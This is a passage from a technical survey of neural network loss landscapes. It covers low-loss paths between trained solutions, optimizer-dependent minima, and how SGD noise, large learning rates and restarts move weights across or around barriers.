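Some low-loss paths come directly from symmetries, which change the weights without changing the function. If a matrix g represents the whole change, Zhao and colleagues apply it gradually:

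w(t) = exp(t log g) · w, for t between 0 and 1

Here exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. The weights are unchanged at t = 0, and the change is complete at t = 1. If g is a half-turn of the two hidden units, the formula gives the rotation at the start of this section. With one hidden unit, the corresponding change multiplies both weights by −1, which has no real logarithm, so the formula gives no path.

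These curves need no training, but they join only networks that compute the same function. They can't fully explain the curves that Garipov and colleagues found between independently trained networks, because predictions changed along those curves.

Zhao and colleagues also propose an approximate version for two-layer nonlinear networks, which changes the hidden units and refits the output weights to compensate. They prove that the change in the outputs is never larger than the original outputs. This guarantee is weak, since a network that always outputs zero would also satisfy it.

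The barrier on the straight line between two solutions depends partly on how sharply the curve joining them bends. If a zero-loss curve has curvature at most κ and joins solutions a distance D apart without a long detour, the straight line stays within about κD²/8 of the curve when κD is small. In the two-unit example, the straight line from a solution to its rotation by an angle φ has a barrier of sin⁴(φ/2), which is 0.0009 for 20 degrees, 0.06 for 60 degrees and 1 for 180 degrees.

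Symmetries also produce straight-line barriers of any height. If the symmetry rescales the ReLUs in the last hidden layer by a factor g, the output halfway between the original and rescaled networks is (2 + g + 1/g)/4 times its correct size, or 25.5 times for g = 100. Zhao and colleagues prove that such barriers have no upper limit, even after the best reordering of that layer's units. But rescaling can create only a limited barrier if the weights stay within a fixed size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of solutions, which would explain why observed barriers are less extreme.

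### Solutions that no low-loss path can join

The network for |x| from the discussion of reordering has two ReLU units, one active at x = 1 and the other at x = −1. On any path that swaps their roles, one unit's input weight must pass through zero. At that point the other unit is active for at most one of the two inputs, so the network outputs 0 for at least one of them, and the average squared error is at least 0.5. A third unit removes this barrier by temporarily taking over one of the two roles.

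Freeman and Bruna give a similar example with two clusters of data, in which every path between two nearly perfect networks reaches a loss of at least 0.5. They also argue that for any ReLU architecture, there is a dataset that makes the set of zero-loss weights disconnected.

Adding hidden units doesn't guarantee that minima are connected if the dataset can grow too. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for every width h, some dataset has disconnected global minima in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, even though two hidden units are enough to fit the data. One solution takes the difference between two input features, which is 1 on every example with a target of 1. The other adds up h features, exactly one of which is 1 on each of those examples.

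All h output weights of the adding solution are positive, but the subtracting solution has a negative one. So on any path from the adding solution to the subtracting one, some output weight must reach zero before any becomes negative. At that point, by construction, the remaining units can't fit the data. This doesn't contradict the theorem about N + 1 units, because the dataset has more than three times as many examples as the network has hidden units.

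The architecture also affects how many separate pieces the set of solutions has. When the input and target are both 1, a linear network with three single-weight layers has zero loss if w₁w₂w₃ = 1. Any nonzero w₁ and w₂ determine w₃, so the solutions form four pieces, one for each combination of signs of w₁ and w₂. A skip connection that carries the input past the first two layers changes the condition to w₃(w₁w₂ + 1) = 1. Then w₁ and w₂ can take any values except those on the curve w₁w₂ = −1, which divides the (w₁, w₂) plane into three pieces. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may help explain why networks with skip connections work well, but they prove it only for this small case.

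### AdamW and Muon can prefer different solutions

In narrow networks, the choice of optimizer can decide which piece of the low-loss region training ends in. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results showing that if AdamW converges with weight decay λ, no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value. For Muon, the same limit applies to each weight matrix's operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

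These limits can favor different solutions even on a small dataset. The inputs are (4, 1), (4, −9) and their negatives, and every target is 1. A network with two ReLU units and no biases can fit the data with either of two functions. The table gives each unit's input weights, up to sign, when the output weights are 1.

| Function | Input weights | Length of the vector | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
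| \|x₁\| / 4 | (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| \|x₁ + x₂\| / 5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.20 |

With suitable weight decay, Muon's limit allows only the function |x₁|/4, and AdamW's allows only |x₁ + x₂|/5. On any path between these functions, some unit has to switch from being active at one input to being active at its negative. During the switch it is inactive at both inputs, and the other unit can be active at only one of them. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, it therefore reaches at least 0.5 on every path.

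Zhang and colleagues prove that such datasets exist for networks with two hidden units. The result depends on the strength of the weight decay. If the decay is weak enough, both limits allow both functions, and the theorem doesn't determine which function each optimizer will find.

In sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the solutions within a single optimizer's limit form one connected set. When the sets for two optimizers don't overlap, a zero-loss path can still join them by passing through solutions outside both sets.

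Zhang and colleagues found no substantial barrier between language models trained with different optimizers. They trained GPT-2 models with about 30 or 50 million weights on five text collections, aligned each pair, and trained a path with one bend between them. For models trained with the same optimizer, the barrier on held-out text was 0.18 to 0.45 on the straight line after alignment and 0.01 to 0.06 on the bent path.

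A bent path also joined an AdamW model with a loss of 3.51 to a Muon model with a loss of 3.48. The loss was between 3.52 and 3.55 at the five intermediate points reported. The separation proved for two hidden units therefore did not appear in these much larger models.

However, AdamW and Muon found different kinds of weights. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest one, so it is low when a few directions dominate. In one weight matrix, it rose smoothly along the path from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. It stayed roughly constant along paths between models trained with the same optimizer.

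On text from other collections, the loss along the path between the AdamW and Muon models fell below the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends, but the intermediate models weren't necessarily better than the better of the two originals.

### How the theorems compare with real networks

The conditions in these theorems range from realistic to far out of reach.

| Result | What it requires | Scale |
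|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | half of the units are removable | roughly true with 32 filters per layer on MNIST |
| Shevchenko and Mondelli, deeper networks | width well above the input dimension | tests with up to 12,800 units per layer |
| *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* | one layer with N + 1 units | 50,001 units for CIFAR-10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Muon solutions | four units per possible activation pattern | about 15 trillion units for 100 examples with 10 features |
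| Baturin, fixed loss level | 2^(n−1) times the width to halve the bound | about 10^236 times the width for MNIST |

The dropout-stability result is the only one of these that could plausibly apply to a network as narrow as a standard ResNet-20, and only if removing half of the network's channels barely increases its loss.

Dropout stability also fits some of the measurements by Draxler and colleagues, who found that loss along their ResNet-20 paths rose much further above that of the end networks on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A harder task probably leaves fewer spare units, though they did not test this by removing any. The results of Shevchenko and Mondelli could also explain why wider networks tend to have lower barriers.

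These theorems don't explain why a path with a single bend is often enough. The general constructions use seven or more segments and often pass through compressed networks, whereas Garipov and colleagues joined full-sized networks with two segments. The theorems also don't explain why the straight line between two copies of a network has no barrier when the copies share their early training.

Proving that a path exists doesn't make it easy to find, which may be why the 2018 methods sometimes failed to connect independent networks.

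## Does SGD itself cross barriers or move along the low-loss paths?

Late in training, SGD moves along low-loss paths, but rarely along the ones that lead to other solutions. Minibatch noise tends to push it away from the sharper stretches of those paths, even where the loss is constant along the path. SGD can get past a barrier with one large step or, much less easily, by climbing slowly. Some reported crossings show only that a barrier lies on a straight line, and the run may have gone around that barrier.

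In practice, an SGD run stays in one region, even though low-loss paths lead away from the point where training ends. The loss barely changes along these paths, so the gradient does little to keep the weights from drifting, and one might expect noise to carry them from one solution toward another.

### SGD keeps moving after the loss stops falling

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, trained image classifiers at a constant learning rate, in most cases long after they had fitted every training example. They measured how far the weights moved between step s and step s + t:

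Δ(s, s + t) = (1/M) Σᵢ (wᵢ(s) − wᵢ(s + t))²

where M is the number of weights. While the loss was falling, the weights took longer to move a given distance the later the measurement began. Once the loss was close to zero, this slowdown ended. Allowing for changes in the strength of the noise, Δ then grew roughly in proportion to t, as in a random walk.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw no sign that the networks had climbed over barriers. Their evidence is indirect. Climbing large barriers would have taken far longer, and a very wide network that probably has no barriers slowed down in the same way. When they cut that network from 10,000 hidden units to 10, the loss leveled off at a higher value and the weights moved as if stuck in local minima. This fits the idea that spare units keep low-loss regions connected.

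Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, traced the valley floor beneath two SGD runs on CIFAR-10. From many points in each run, they ran full-batch gradient descent until the training loss was about 0.005. They then checked the loss at ten points on the line between each pair of successive low-loss points. If it was too high, they added a point from halfway between the pair in training time.

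The final chains had 2,700 points for a ResNet-18 and 4,020 for a VGG-16. After the first few epochs, the loss stayed close to zero along both chains, so each run was moving above a connected valley floor. The method added points wherever it found a barrier, so distant points on the floor could still have a barrier on the straight line between them.

Such a run may fail to reach another known solution partly by chance, because the low-loss region has so many dimensions that a random walk would almost never follow one particular path across it. But noise can also produce a force that favors some parts of the region over others.

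### Why noise favors the flatter parts of a valley

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab propose this explanation in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Their model is a river valley with a level floor, where x is the distance from the floor, y the position along it and g(y) the sharpness of the walls:

L(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

Adding random noise to gradient flow gives

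dx/dt = −g(y)x + noise

dy/dt = −½g′(y)x² + noise

The strength of the noise is its temperature T, which for SGD is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the walls are steep, x fluctuates much faster than y changes, and its mean square settles at T/g(y). Putting this average into the equation for y gives a force of

−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −d/dy [(T/2) ln g(y)]

The weights therefore drift as if the valley floor had height (T/2) ln g(y), although the paper's equations omit the factor ½. The drift comes from an entropic force that vanishes without noise and pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley. Liu and Hu's model of the river valley contains the same logarithm.

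In the long run, the probability of finding the weights at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the walls are four times as sharp at one place as at another, the weights are half as likely to be at the sharper place. If they are four times as sharp in each of 100 independent directions, the probability is multiplied by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Even a 10% rise in sharpness in each of 1,000 directions multiplies the probability by about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

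A fourfold rise in curvature along 100 directions has the same effect as a loss barrier about 69T high. The force can therefore also push the weights up a slope in the loss if the slope is gentle enough.

However, the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others. Wei and Schwab assume that its variance in each direction is proportional to the sharpness there, as measurements near solutions suggest. The mean square of x is then about η/(2B) in every steep direction, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. With this noise, the force lowers the sum of the sharpnesses instead of the sum of their logarithms. It still favors flatter places, but the probabilities above no longer apply exactly.

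### Sharpness rises inside low-loss paths

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They connected independently trained networks with AutoNEB, the elastic-band method, and measured sharpness and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues along each path.

Both rose toward the interior of the paths, although there was no loss barrier. The largest eigenvalues, estimated separately on one path, all increased too. The loss was often lower inside the path than at its ends, probably because the points inside had received extra training.

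Di Carlo and colleagues argue that lower loss alone does not explain the higher sharpness, because the loss fell only near the ends of the path and then stayed roughly constant while the sharpness kept rising.

Another possible reason is the way AutoNEB builds the path. It looks for points with low loss, not low sharpness, and its four rounds of training lasted only 25 epochs in total, while SGD had 200 epochs to bring the end networks to flatter regions. A flatter path might therefore exist between the same two networks. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of path-finding methods could bias the results.

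### Models drift back when they are held on the path

To measure the force directly, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks at points inside a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. Moving them after every step would have removed the effect, because the force appears only once noise has carried the weights away from the floor.

The networks drifted back to the nearer end of the path, even though the loss rose slightly toward that end, and those that started deeper inside took longer. The drift was faster with smaller batches. It was also faster with higher learning rates, even after adjusting for the larger steps by measuring time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. This is good evidence that noise causes the drift, since a slope in the loss alone would have much the same effect at every batch size.

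The time to return grew roughly exponentially with batch size, whereas the simple valley model predicts proportional growth. The rise in loss near the end may explain some of the difference, because a weaker force is less able to overcome it.

Networks trained with Adam or momentum drifted back faster than those trained with plain SGD. For momentum, this may partly reflect larger effective steps.

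Without the projection, SGD left the path. The experiment therefore shows that noise pushes the weights back along these paths, but not that an ordinary run started in the middle would return to either end. It also doesn't rule out flatter routes away from a solution in untested directions.

### Sharpness barriers outlast loss barriers

In their version of the branching experiment, Di Carlo and colleagues measured the loss and the sharpness along the straight line between the two final copies. For each measure, they divided the highest value by the lowest.

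When the copies separated early, this ratio was larger for the loss than for the sharpness. With later separation, the loss barrier shrank quickly but the sharpness still rose between the copies, so the ratio became larger for the sharpness. The pattern was similar for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that the loss determines the region early in training, while entropic forces matter more later. The ratios alone don't establish this, because they don't measure force. If the loss doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2 but the barrier is only 0.001 high. The effect of doubling the sharpness depends on the temperature and on how many directions become sharper.

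### Three meanings of "crossing a barrier"

Researchers use the phrase for three different events, which require different measurements.

| Event | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A single step lands on the other side of a barrier | the loss on the line between the weights before and after the step |
| Noise carries the weights up and over a barrier in many small steps | the loss at the weights that the run visits |
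| A barrier lies on the line between two distant checkpoints | the loss on that line, which doesn't show whether the run went over the barrier or around it |

Gradient descent can step over a barrier in the two-weight loss, (1 − w₁w₂)². From (1.5, 1.5), gradient flow descends to the solution at (1, 1). Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.45 instead jumps to about (−0.19, −0.19) in a single step and then settles at (−1, −1). Along the straight line of that first step, the loss falls to 0 at (1, 1) and then rises to 1 at the origin.

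The run has moved into the other valley, but the loss at the points it visits only falls, from 1.56 to 0.93, 0.77, 0.37 and lower. A loss curve recorded during training can therefore fail to show such a crossing. Xing and colleagues did measure the loss between steps and found that SGD rarely stepped over barriers.

### The catapult effect

Large steps early in training can also make the loss rise sharply and then fall. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) call this the catapult effect and explain it with a linear network that has n hidden units. For an input of 1, the network outputs f = u·v/√n, where u and v are its two lists of weights. The target is 0 and the loss is f²/2.

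Let λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero. Each step of gradient descent changes f and λ as follows:

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In a very wide network, the terms divided by n are negligible at first. What happens next depends on the learning rate η and the starting value of λ:

- Below 2/λ, the output shrinks at every step and λ hardly changes.
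- Between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output grows until the terms divided by n matter. These terms then reduce λ, and once it is below 2/η, the loss can fall to zero.
- Above 4/λ, the output and λ both grow and training diverges.

With n = 100, η = 1.5, f = 1 and λ = 2, for example, the network is in the middle range.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 1.96 | 6.98 | 17.28 | 9.99 | 0.02 |
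| λ | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.93 | 1.69 | 0.93 | 0.16 |

The loss rises about 35-fold in three steps and is almost zero two steps later. The network ends up in a much flatter place than it would have reached with a low learning rate. This process doesn't require minibatch noise, unlike the entropic force.

Lewkowycz and colleagues observed the same pattern in a fully connected network on MNIST and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, both trained with squared error. The initial rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps. Networks with ReLUs tolerated learning rates up to about 12/λ instead of 4/λ.

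A temporary rise in loss doesn't prove that a barrier was in the way. In the linear example, the loss along the first step falls to zero about a third of the way and then rises to 1.96. The step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher on the opposite wall. The network could also have reached a flat solution without any rise in loss, by shrinking all its weights toward zero.

In deeper networks, large steps may well carry the weights into another basin. Lucas and colleagues hypothesize that the catapult effect may explain why high learning rates led to barriers on the straight lines from initial to final weights in their experiments.

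### Climbing a barrier slowly

If the steps are too small to jump over a barrier, noise has to carry the weights up it. A standard formula from physics gives the average time τ that this takes:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

Here ΔE is the height of the barrier and τ₀ sets the time scale. If ΔE is ten times the temperature, doubling the batch size halves the temperature and makes the wait about 22,000 times as long.

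*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) makes the same point that a barrier that is high compared with the noise can trap an SGD run for an extremely long time. SGD doesn't need to climb a barrier if a path leads out of the region without any rise in loss. This formula may also fail when the noise has occasional very large fluctuations.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, built a linear network with three layers, 170 weights and two features to learn, to study slow escapes from a local minimum. Weight decay creates a local minimum where the network ignores a feature. If a feature has strength s, each of the three layers contributes about s^(1/3), so the penalty on the squared weights grows as s^(2/3). The benefit of learning the feature grows in proportion to s, so for a very small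 s the penalty is much larger than the benefit.

The network learned both features in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it in a state where it did not use one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning that feature. In another test, the logarithm of the escape time increased almost linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the formula predicts.

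However, they varied only the learning rate in that test, and a lower rate slows all movement as well as reducing the noise. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would separate the two effects better. Ersoy and Wiesner propose that slow escapes explain grokking, but their main experiments show only that a small network can escape from a trap they built for it. The networks that started from random weights never fell into the trap.

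### Learning-rate restarts

Some training schedules repeatedly lower the learning rate and then raise it abruptly to its starting value. A popular explanation is that each restart helps SGD escape one local minimum and find another. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* with a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. The learning rate fell from 0.05 to almost zero over cycles of 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs.

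They compared the weights at the ends of the last three cycles, after epochs 30, 70 and 150. The training loss rose well above its values at both ends on the lines from epoch 30 to epoch 150 and from epoch 70 to epoch 150. In a run that lowered the learning rate in steps, without restarts, they found no barrier on any of three lines between checkpoints. The longest ran from epoch 55 to epoch 165.

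Gotmare and colleagues conclude that SGD with restarts moves over barriers, but their experiment doesn't show whether the run went over the barriers or around them. They define a crossing by the loss on the straight line between two checkpoints, and the run didn't follow that line. They also found a low-loss path with one bend between each pair of checkpoints, so there was a way around each barrier.

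The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the restarts. The run without them cut its learning rate at epoch 60 and never raised it again, so it had less chance to move far afterward. A run that kept a high learning rate for longer and then lowered it once might have produced the same barriers.

Gotmare and colleagues doubt that restarts help SGD escape from local minima. They plotted the loss on a plane through the checkpoints from epochs 70 and 150 and the bend of the path between them. Neither checkpoint was strictly a local minimum, and they didn't appear to lie in different basins. In a longer version of the study, *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018), they add that a single gradual decrease in the learning rate over the whole run consistently worked well. They suspect that the gradual decrease contributes more to the success of these schedules than the restarts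 do.
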